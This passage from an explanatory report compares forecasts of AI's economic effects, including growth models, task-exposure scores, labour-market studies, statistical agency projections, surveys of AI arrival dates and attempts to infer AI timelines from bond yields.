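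Defenders of the explosive models can reply that the objection holds only if there is some task machines can't do. If AI and robots can replace people in every task, labour doesn't cap output. Defenders can also point to the table, where output could grow tenfold even with one task in ten left to people, far more than the surveyed economists forecast. Human bottlenecks would eventually end the acceleration, but perhaps only after decades of very fast growth.

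A weakness of the second reply is that machines cost money, and somebody has to build them and the power stations they need. Bottlenecks can also come from sources other than human labor, such as slow clinical trials, limited land, and governments that refuse permission. Some people will keep paying for a human priest or nursery teacher, and such services could come to make up most spending as everything else gets cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves acknowledge regulatory and physical constraints, which is partly why they give explosive growth only even odds.

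### Different machines, different economics

Much of the gap between the two groups comes from the AI systems they assume. Acemoglu assumes AI that saves about a quarter of the labour in 4.6% of the economy, while Korinek assumes AI that can do virtually everything. The two results are compatible, because an economist could accept Acemoglu's figure for language models as they were in 2023 and Korinek's for AGI. Aghion and Bunel leave the automation of research out of their calculation and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. Filippucci and colleagues say growth could be faster and accelerate if AI matches people in all cognitive tasks.

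Acemoglu's formula is accurate only for small changes, so it would underestimate the effect of AGI even if its inputs assumed more capable AI. If AI could do every task and remove all labour costs, the formula would give a gain of 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. But cutting costs by 57% means producing the same output with 43% of the resources, which would allow 2.3 times as much output, or growth of 8.8% a year. Even 8.8% is too low for such an economy, because it leaves out the extra machines that the savings could pay for and any speed-up in research.

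The two groups also disagree about how capable AI would affect the economy. The surveyed economists forecast only about one extra percentage point of annual growth in the late 2040s, even in a scenario where machines surpass people at most tasks. An extra point a year for 20 years would raise output by 22%, which the simple bottleneck model predicts from automating just 18% of tasks. These economists must expect something besides a shortage of capable AI to hold growth back.

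The most important remaining question is whether AI will automate all tasks or only most of them, since the last few per cent change the results in the table enormously. Another is how easily people can replace a scarce human service with a cheap automated one. If they readily use an AI tutor instead of a teacher, teaching is not a bottleneck. The models also use different assumptions about how fast companies can build machines and power stations, and whether more research effort keeps producing useful ideas. The smaller estimates assume that adoption will follow the path of earlier technologies, while the models that predict explosive growth mostly assume that firms use whatever works. Evidence on exposure to today's language models can't settle any of these points.

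### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The OECD has revised its estimates upwards since 2024. Its 2025 update, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimates that AI will add 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. The original paper's estimate for the US was 0.4–0.9 points. A later version of *Miracle or Myth?* gives 0.3–0.9 points for total factor productivity, according to the abstract quoted by himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*, a Japanese economics blog. Applying the multiplier of 1.5 converts this to 0.45–1.35 points of labour productivity growth, which is close to the 2025 update's range.

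The 2025 update mainly changed the adoption figures. It made the data on current use comparable between countries and revised the projections of how AI will spread. In the fastest scenario, firms adopt AI as quickly as people adopted mobile phones.

*AI Meets Trade*, from March 2026, extends the calculation to all OECD and G20 countries and adds international trade. In its central scenario, AI raises growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year, depending on the country. The gains would be about 50% larger if AI spread at the pace of mobile phones, and about 40% smaller if it spread at the pace of electricity. Countries that are slow to adopt AI still benefit from cheaper imports, which account for up to half of the gains in parts of Latin America and in central and eastern Europe. But a country that didn't adopt AI at all would gain little, because its exporters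 would compete with cheaper foreign rivals.

The exposure data are badly out of date. The baseline in *AI Meets Trade* still counts a task as exposed only if language models could speed it up considerably with the abilities they had in 2023, well before Claude Opus 4.5 and other systems that can work through tasks lasting hours. An alternative measure allows for broader capabilities but comes from the same set of ratings. *AI Meets Trade* also keeps the gain per task at 30%, to be cautious, although it cites newer research on legal work that found gains of 34% to 140%.

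New exposure ratings would probably raise the estimates, but by a limited amount. If every task in the economy were exposed and Aghion and Bunel's other inputs stayed the same, their result would rise from 0.68 to 1.14 points a year. When Arnon also counted tasks of which AI can do less than half, the exposed share of GDP rose from 40% to 48% and the gain by 2075 rose from 3.7% to 4.4%. These economists would have to change the structure of their calculations as well as the inputs to reach the growth rates of the explosive models.

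Recent productivity figures provide a first, uncertain check. In March 2026, The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated a boost of 0.25–0.5 points over the previous year by multiplying the increase in hours of AI use by the efficiency gain. That is many times Arnon's 0.01 points for 2025. But the article calls this estimate "almost certainly too generous" because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively.

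In the same month, the economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that US productivity data, after a large upward revision, were showing signs of gains from AI. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* is more cautious, saying that recent figures may partly reflect AI but that clear signs are hard to detect in official statistics. Other causes of year-to-year changes in productivity can easily hide a contribution of a few tenths of a percentage point, so it may take several more years of data to distinguish Arnon's estimate from Aghion and Bunel's.

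## Forecasts of jobs and occupations

A forecast of national output doesn't tell an office clerk whether anyone will still want to hire her. For that, people turn to figures such as these:

- AI could affect at least half of the tasks of about 19% of US workers. This is an exposure score, which measures what AI could help with.
- The US will have 752,100 fewer office and administrative jobs in 2035 than in 2025. This is a government projection, and it assumes full employment.
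- About 40% of large employers expect to cut staff where AI can automate tasks. This is a count of companies' plans.
- Unemployment could reach 10–20% by 2030. This is one executive's warning.

News reports often treat all four as forecasts of the jobs AI will destroy, but only the last is about unemployment.

### Exposure scores

The best-known exposure scores, which Acemoglu and Arnon used in their growth estimates, come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. They concluded that around 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by AI, and about 19% could have at least half affected.

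A travel agent with ten tasks belongs to the 19% if AI could halve the time she needs for five of them, however little or much of her day those five take. She might still do all ten herself, only faster. AI Impacts' "full automation of labour" is a far stronger claim because it covers her entire job.

People had already misread an older figure of this kind. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. They worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations, based on nine characteristics such as the need for originality or finger dexterity. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations that the model rated more than 70% likely to be automatable.

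Many people took this to mean that 47% of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne had written that they were estimating only what computers might be able to do, not how many jobs would actually be automated. But they also suggested that the high-risk jobs could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which made the figure easy to mistake for a forecast of job losses within that period.

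The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine five sets of scores, including those by Eloundou and colleagues, and sort 831 occupations into four groups from "low" to "very high". The bureau warns that a category is not a forecast of employment, wages, productivity or AI adoption. The categories are also relative, so the ranking would stay the same if AI became twice as useful in every occupation. Three of the five sets of scores rate what AI could do in theory, based on the abilities it had by mid-2023.

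### From a task to a job

Even when AI can do a task, whether employment falls depends on several further steps. In a hypothetical country, 1,000 translators each translate 1,500 pages a year, at one hour per page. A new program can translate a page in seconds.

- **Quality and cost:** The program makes mistakes, and a translator needs 30 minutes to check and correct each page. The program itself costs almost nothing.
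- **Adoption:** After five years, translators use it for 60% of pages. The average page then takes 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42 minutes, which is 30% less than before.
- **Demand:** Competition lowers the price of a page by 30% too, so customers order more pages.
- **New tasks:** Some customers start using the program themselves and pay professionals to check the results. This creates work for 50 translators.

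The outcome depends on how many more pages customers order. If they are mostly companies with shelves of untranslated manuals, they might order 60% more. If they are mostly courts, which translate what the law requires, they might order only 10% more:

| | Companies | Courts |
|---|---|---|
| Pages a year before | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Pages a year after | 2,400,000 | 1,650,000 |
| Translators needed for these pages | 1,120 | 770 |
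| Translators needed for new tasks | 50 | 50 |
| Total, compared with 1,000 before | 1,170 | 820 |

The translators' exposure score is the same in both cases. Without the new tasks, customers would have to order 43% more pages (1 / 0.7 = 1.43) to keep everyone employed.

Changes in wages limit both job growth and job losses. When there is more work for translators, agencies have to offer higher pay to attract them, which raises prices and reduces orders. Some translators accept lower pay and keep their jobs when work is shrinking. AI can therefore lower pay in an occupation with little change in the number of people in it.

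Adoption may be the slowest of these steps. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* that Anthropic found actual use of AI tools to be a fraction of what the tools could do.

### The MIT study of more than 6,000 tasks

Exposure scores are judgements about what AI could do. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT's FutureTech group, instead tested AI on the tasks and had experienced workers mark the results.

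The team started with 18,786 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. GPT-4 selected the 63% that it judged a language model could shorten by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. Markers with at least six months' experience in the occupation each marked five answers to the same example, without knowing that AI had written them. The published results cover 6,648 tasks and almost 61,000 marks.

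Answers were scored from 1 to 9. A 7 means "minimally sufficient", or good enough for a manager to accept without edits. An 8 matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 is better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Legal tasks had the lowest pass rate, at 50%. Installation, maintenance and repair tasks had the highest, at 69%, but these included only paperwork and other written work.

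AI's pass rate was only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long. In METR's tests, which consist mostly of programming and research tasks, the success rate falls about four times as steeply with task length. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is improving gradually at nearly everything, rather than suddenly mastering one group of tasks after another.

In Mertens and colleagues' study, the length of task that AI could complete at a given pass rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. This result is easy to misread because task length has little effect on the pass rate in this study, so a doubling corresponds to a gain of only about two percentage points in the pass rate on any particular task. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the pass rate itself, which rose by 8–10 percentage points a year.

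The best models' pass rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the spring of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Their odds of success grew by about 40% a year, from 1.5:1 to at least 2.3:1. If the odds keep growing at that rate, they will be roughly 10:1 in early 2030, a pass rate of 91%. The study's full calculation gives 88–97% for most tasks in the data, depending on their length. It gives 85–96% for work at least as good as an average employee's.

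The authors call this an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing so fast. But it may not be one, because the newest models they studied date from August 2025, shortly before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

Even a 97% pass rate would not mean that AI could replace 97% of workers, or any particular worker. Suppose an assistant sends 20 letters a day, and AI writes each one acceptably 95% of the time. On average, one letter a day is unacceptable, and the chance that all 20 are acceptable is 36%. Unless mistakes are harmless or easy to spot, somebody has to read every letter. AI was far less reliable than this during the study, when the best models reached an 80% pass rate only on tasks of up to about five minutes.

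The examples also came with all the information needed to complete them, and the answer was always a text of at most 700 words. The study leaves out work such as finding out what a boss wants, looking for last year's contract or ringing a supplier who hasn't replied. It also leaves out purely physical tasks and doesn't consider whether using AI would be cost-effective. The projections for average-quality work partly address the objection that "minimally sufficient" is a low standard, but not these other objections.

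### Projections by statistical agencies

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) put US employment at 176.2 million jobs in 2035, up 3.5% from 170.3 million in 2025. The bureau includes AI by adjusting individual occupations and industries:

| Occupations | Projected change, 2025–35 | How AI enters |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | +34.6% | Companies need them to develop and use AI |
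| Computer and mathematical, all | +7.3% | AI and other digital tools spread |
| Sales | −1.4% | AI joins e-commerce in reducing demand |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% | Automation tools take over routine work |

The bureau makes such adjustments conservatively, when it has convincing evidence of a lasting change. Its projection of total employment could not show mass unemployment from AI, because the bureau projects the size of the labour force and then assumes full employment. Even if it expected AI to eliminate half of all office jobs, its method would place those workers in other occupations by 2035. The slow projected growth in total employment, compared with 10.9% in the previous decade, therefore mainly reflects slow growth in the labour force.

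The bureau also assumes that productivity will grow about as it has in the past. If growth sped up equally in every industry, the same workers would produce more and the projections would not change. Uneven growth would change them, but the bureau says it has no data to estimate the differences between industries. It describes the projections as what would happen under its assumptions, not as a forecast, and warns that they are unlikely to be reasonable if technology advances much faster than before. Because the projections assume a fairly normal economy, they are useful to a student choosing between nursing and office work in such an economy but are not evidence that it will continue.

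### Employers' plans

The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 large employers, which together employ over 14 million workers in 55 economies, for its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, published in January 2025. About 40% expected to reduce their workforce where AI could automate tasks, while about two-thirds planned to hire people with AI skills.

The 40% is a share of employers, not of jobs, so a bank that plans to cut three jobs counts as much as one that plans to cut 3,000. Yotzov and colleagues asked firms to estimate the effect on jobs, and the firms expected a loss of only 0.7%.

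The Forum also used international employment statistics to scale up the employers' answers, and forecast 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost ones by 2030. These totals include the effects of ageing populations, the shift to clean energy, trade disputes and many other factors, though press reports often link them to AI. The Forum attributed 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the lost ones to AI and other information processing.

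Managers know their own plans better than any outside forecaster. But they answered the survey in 2024, before most of them could have tried AI systems that work through long tasks unaided. Few can foresee what their competitors will do, and if a rival uses AI to cut its prices, a firm that planned to keep all its staff may have to let some go. The survey also can't capture hiring by companies that don't exist yet.

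### Employment so far

The strongest sign of an effect on employment comes from young workers in the US. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study, analysed payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million people each month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%.

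Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. An earlier version of the study gave 13% for that month but used a different calculation, so comparing 13% with 19% exaggerates the change. Firms were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs but not dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, and absent where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

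The authors present these results as descriptive, and critics have offered other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose steeply from 2022 and could have led firms to hire less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and several other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows how far young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth:

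| Adjusted for | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. The gap also remains when technology firms are excluded, so a slump in that industry can't fully explain it. But adjusting for education halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remainder could be due to chance. Graduates' prospects may have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be especially good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

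Two further findings are reasons for caution. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although the difference had returned to about its earlier level by November 2022. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations.

Researchers in Denmark can run a different test because they know which workplaces have adopted AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how earnings and hours changed for adopters and non-adopters after chatbots arrived. On average, chatbots had no measurable effect on either by December 2024, and the data rule out effects larger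 than 2%.

They also found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as in the US. But workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots had not cut young staff more than others had. If chatbots were replacing junior workers, the cuts should have been larger where chatbot use was highest.

This is the best evidence against the idea that AI caused the decline, though it has gaps. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had still used them at work, so the study compares more AI use with less. Firms might also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they have adopted it. And the records end in 2024, before AI could work through tasks lasting hours. The Danish result therefore does little to explain why the American gap widened in 2025 and 2026.

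Official US statistics show a mild slowdown in occupations exposed to AI. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Some of these occupations lost many jobs, but the group as a whole lost only about 20,000 out of about 10 million.

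### Dario Amodei's unemployment prediction

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which published the interview, also quotes him describing a future in which the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job. He attached no probability to the warning.

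The entry-level job losses in the warning seem too small to produce its unemployment figure of 10–20%. In the Stanford data, workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations make up less than 6% of all employees. If half of them lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise by less than 3 percentage points. "Entry-level" may cover more people than that, but unemployment of 10–20% would almost certainly also require heavy losses among experienced workers, who have been doing fine so far.

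Amodei's later statements point in different directions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, traces them:

- In January 2026, he wrote that AI acts as a "general labor substitute for humans" and could create a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed or very badly paid.
- In May, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive.
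- In June, he argued that large and lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

The statement from May is reassuring only if customers buy about ten times as much. Otherwise, fewer people can do all the work, as with court translators. The May statement is compatible with the other two if humans do their 10% only until AI can do that part as well.

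Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised US unemployment, which was 4.2% in June. He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, though he noted that hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI had slowed.

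His finding is consistent with the Stanford study. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a café instead is not unemployed, and one who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Unemployment can also stay low because people stop looking for work, as the surveyed economists forecast for the rapid scenario.

An unemployment rate of 4.2% in 2026 doesn't refute a prediction for 2030 either. During the financial crisis, US unemployment rose from 5% to 10% in under two years. But the prediction requires a shock at least that large. In September 2026, Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. Only the most extreme one, in which AI probably improves itself and firms adopt it unusually fast, includes such a shock, with unemployment rising to 11.9%. Axios' *New research sketches out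 how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that the economists think it could become clear within the next year or two which path the economy is on, unless an unrelated shock hides the early signs.

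## Whether the forecasts can be put on one scale

Taken together, the forecasts seem to predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, machines that can do every task in 2042, and a US economy that still grows by only 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. The table shows what each effort actually forecasts. Growth calculations and job forecasts come in many kinds, so the sixth row gives the range of published growth results and the seventh uses the US Bureau of Labor Statistics as an example of a job forecast.

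| Forecast | Event or quantity | Physical work | Cost condition | Stage | Who decides that it happened | What it assumes | Who answered | Date of answers | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | HLMI (every task); full automation of labour (every occupation) | Yes | Cheaper than people | Capability | Nobody | For HLMI, that science continues undisrupted | 1,580 published AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042; 2098 |
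| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | No | Up to five times human cost | Capability, on sale | The panel | Agreement before 2100 | Experts on AI, policy and economics | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests | One test, the model car | None | Capability, publicly known | Metaculus | Nothing | About 1,900 site users | 26 October 2026 | November 2030 |
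| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | No | None stated | Capability, inside a company | Nobody | No deliberate slowdown | Its own forecasters | November 2026 | Probably 2027 |
| Karger and colleagues | US growth, 2045–49 | Whole economy | None | Effect | Official statistics | Nothing; or rapid AI progress by 2030 | 69 economists | October 2025 to February 2026 | 2.5%; 3.5% |
| Growth calculations | Growth that AI adds | Varies | Low estimates count only profitable uses | Effect | Nobody | Anything from AI as of 2023 to full automation | Nobody (models) | 2023–26 | 0.1 to over 15 points a year |
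| Bureau of Labor Statistics | US jobs in 2035 | All occupations | None | Effect | Official statistics | Full employment | The bureau's staff | 2026 | Total up 3.5%, office support down 4.0% |

### What arithmetic can correct

Differences in units are the easiest to remove. For example, multiplying a gain in total factor productivity by 1.5 converts it into a gain in labour productivity.

A condition is also easy to remove if the forecaster gave its probability. The panel gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, which moves its forecast from 2050 to roughly 2057. But AI Impacts didn't ask how likely a disruption to science is, and the AI Futures Project gave no probability for a slowdown, so readers have to supply their own. Suppose "probably" means a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a reader gives a 30% chance to a slowdown that would delay the superhuman AI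 researcher past 2027. Her overall chance is 0.7 × 60% = 42%, so her median is later than 2027.

The answers can be corrected only roughly for their age. The HLMI date moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two AI Impacts surveys. At that pace, it would have reached about 2034 by November 2026. But the Metaculus median for general AI moved seven months later between early 2025 and October 2026. If the researchers' views had changed that little, their date would still be about 2042.

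Surveys also differ in how they combine individual forecasts. AI Impacts averages people's probabilities, while the Forecasting Research Institute takes the median answer. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, this choice mattered mostly for the early and late parts of the curve, so it is fairly safe to compare the years in which different surveys' combined forecasts reach 50% probability, but not the years in which they reach 10% or 90%.

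No calculation can convert a forecast of one event into a forecast of another. For example, the number of years between the panel's AGI and HLMI depends on robots and prices, which neither survey asked about separately. Sarma and colleagues suspect that forecasting platforms give earlier dates than surveys partly because platform questions need narrow, checkable tests, which are easier to pass. They don't estimate how many years of the difference this explains.

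### Ordering events by what they require

Forecasts of different events can still limit each other. A bridge can't open before it is built, so someone who gives a 30% chance that it will be finished by 2030 can't consistently give a 40% chance that it will open by then. In general, if one event requires another, its probability by any given year can't be higher than the other's, and its median forecast date can't be earlier.

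The forecasts for HLMI and the panel's AGI seem to break this rule. HLMI means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they could do office work at less than five times the cost of a person. HLMI would therefore meet both of the panel's criteria once it is on sale. Yet HLMI, the harder event, is forecast for 2042, while AGI is forecast for 2050, or 2057 without the panel's condition.

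The two dates don't contradict each other, because different people gave them. The rule limits what one person can consistently believe, but AI researchers can expect faster progress than a panel that includes economists and policy specialists. The panel's date also has to allow time for a company to bring the system to market and for a majority to recognise it as AGI. Apart from those delays, researchers who expect HLMI in 2042 should expect the panel's easier kind of AGI by then at the latest. The two groups therefore probably disagree by more than the gap between their headline years.

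The AI Impacts survey contains a contradiction. In 2023, respondents who were asked for probabilities gave HLMI a median chance of 30% by 2043. But 80,000 Hours reports that the median chance of AI being able to do an AI researcher's job by then was only 10%. For 2033, the figures were 10% for HLMI and 5% for the job. Machines that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks, so the job should have been at least as likely as HLMI. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference in outlook between the two groups is unlikely to explain the threefold gap in the 2043 figures.

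AI research involves hardly any physical work, so this gap between tasks and occupations can't come only from people picturing physical work when they read "occupation". Whatever the cause, the HLMI date is a poor guide to when these researchers expect AI to be able to do their work.

### Arrival in the 2040s and growth of 2.5%

The ordering check can't show whether an arrival date of 2042–2050 is consistent with growth of 2.5–3% in the late 2040s, because neither HLMI nor the panel's AGI implies any particular growth rate.

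The panel's median date is compatible with the economists' median growth rate. The panel's answers imply roughly a 35% chance of AGI by 2047. Someone who agreed and expected AGI to bring growth of 20% a year could still give an ordinary median growth forecast, but their 90th percentile should be at least 20%. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median 90th percentile for the late 2040s was only 5.0% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts. The researchers' date of 2042 is harder to reconcile with ordinary growth, because it implies that HLMI is more likely than not by 2047. If someone shared that view and expected an immediate boom, their median forecast would be a boom.

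One explanation is that different people gave the arrival and growth forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides a partial test, because it asked the same people about both. Hadshar gives these medians from the survey at the end of the tournament, where the growth is that of world output:

| | AGI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
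| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| Domain experts only | 20% | 15% | 5% |

If growth above 15% requires AGI, dividing the second column by the first gives a rough probability of such growth by 2070, given AGI by then. It is about 30% for superforecasters, 65% for all experts and 75% for domain experts, so the groups disagree about what AGI would do. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed saw about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion once machines can do every task. They would therefore probably forecast faster growth than the economists did.

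But differences in who was surveyed can't fully explain this. Karger and colleagues found that employees of AI companies also had a median forecast of 2.5% growth. Economists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast about 3% growth for 2050, which was the panel's median year for AGI.

Slow adoption alone could reconcile the headline figures. If HLMI arrives in 2042, firms will have had only three to seven years to use it by the late 2040s, and electricity took decades to raise productivity. Slow adoption was also the reason economists gave most often for their modest forecasts. It explains their 3.5% growth forecast in the rapid scenario less well, because it would have to hold growth back for at least 15 years.

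Bottlenecks are more plausible with the panel's AGI, which leaves physical work to people, than with HLMI, which leaves no task that only people can do. In the simple bottleneck model, automating half of all tasks over 20 years adds about 3.5 points to annual growth. With ordinary growth of 2%, the total is about 5.5%, close to the 5.3% AI experts forecast for the rapid scenario. The economists' lower forecast is harder to explain this way. The evidence for bottlenecks is mostly indirect and comes from earlier technologies such as computers.

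The last explanation is that people don't connect their beliefs about AI with their beliefs about growth. The tournament survey shows that forecasters can fail to connect even two questions about growth. In all three groups, the median chance of growth above 15% was lower by 2100 than by 2070, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The same number of people answered both questions, so unless different people skipped them, some must have contradicted themselves, because the median can't fall if nobody's answer does. The 2070 question called the event "transformative AI", which may have made people think of machines instead of growth statistics. Some of the surveyed economists' growth answers also contradicted each other.

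The headline figures are therefore compatible, mainly because adoption takes time. The forecast of 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario most needs defending. Slow adoption and bottlenecks could together produce that figure, but the tournament answers give reason to suspect that some respondents never worked out how such machines would affect the economy.

### Reading a date from interest rates

Investors in government bonds can lose money if they misjudge the future, so bond prices might contain a forecast too. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tried to infer AI timelines from real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. They used a standard formula:

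*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. *ρ* measures how much people prefer the present to the future, partly because they might not live to see it. *σ* measures how strongly people want to keep their consumption steady over time.

At 30% growth, a household that spends $50,000 a year could spend almost $700,000 ten years later. It would have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, which would push interest rates up. A household that expected human extinction would have no reason to save either, so expecting either outcome from AI should raise rates. With *σ* = 1 and *ρ* = 1%, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

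To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance of extinction, and otherwise growth jumps to 30%. Until then, growth is 1.8%. The table shows how much different timelines would add to the 30-year real rate:

| Chance of transformative AI | Percentage points added |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
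| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The model gives a rate of 2.8% if there is no chance of transformative AI, while the actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors considered transformative AI very unlikely within ten years and not particularly likely even within 30 to 50.

Interest rates depend on expected growth and survival, so at best they reflect a forecast of AI's effects and can't show when investors expect a capability to exist. If investors expected HLMI in 2042, the researchers' date, and thought it would bring 30% growth, rates would be at least three percentage points higher. Investors who expected HLMI in the same year but growth of 3% afterwards would have little reason to demand higher rates.

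In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the same economists used forecasts for 89 countries and found that real rates are higher when expected growth is higher. This is only weak evidence about a boom of 30% a year, which no country has experienced. For extinction, they relied on studies of individuals, such as one that found people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy.

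One objection is that uncertainty makes people save more, which lowers rates. If growth follows a common type of distribution (the lognormal), the formula becomes

*r* = *ρ* + *σg* − ½*σ*²*V*,

where *V* is the variance of growth. With *σ* = 1, a standard deviation of 14 percentage points lowers the rate by about one point, enough to hide one extra point of expected growth. Hiding the jump from 2% to 30% growth would take a standard deviation of about 75 points. Uncertainty can therefore easily hide a modest effect of AI, but not the expectation of a full boom.

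Chow and colleagues accept two possible exceptions to the link between growth and interest rates. If AI creates valuable new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, people may want to save for them even if they expect to be much richer. And if people care only about how their spending compares with other people's, a boom that benefits everyone equally gives them no reason to save less.

Critics also object that if only a few people get rich, everyone else would still want to save. Chow and colleagues reply that interest rates reflect investors' views roughly in proportion to their wealth, and that 30% growth would be impossible unless the whole economy benefited.

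Investors may also be wrong. The counterargument is that anyone who knew better could then make an enormous profit. A three-point rise in rates would reduce the value of privately held US government bonds by about $2 trillion, roughly half of it in long-term bonds. But collecting that profit could mean waiting many years for other investors to change their minds. Real 30-year rates also rose by two points in 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and monetary policy. Movements of that size could easily hide the 1.1-point rise expected from a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

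Later research has put even the direction of the effect in doubt. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. On average, yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that coincided with the Metaculus forecast for general AI moving to an earlier date. Under the simple formula, good news about AI should have raised yields.

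In the simplest model in *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. The extreme outcome could be extinction or unlimited wealth. Andrews and Farboodi explain that bond prices can't distinguish between the two because financial assets would be worthless in both.

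Yields could also fall while investors expect faster growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls almost to zero. This can happen if AI makes shareholders richer but the households whose demand determines the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. But Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), predicted one-year interest rates of 10–16%. In that model, wealthier households will control more of the future AI workforce, so households compete to build up wealth before that workforce arrives.

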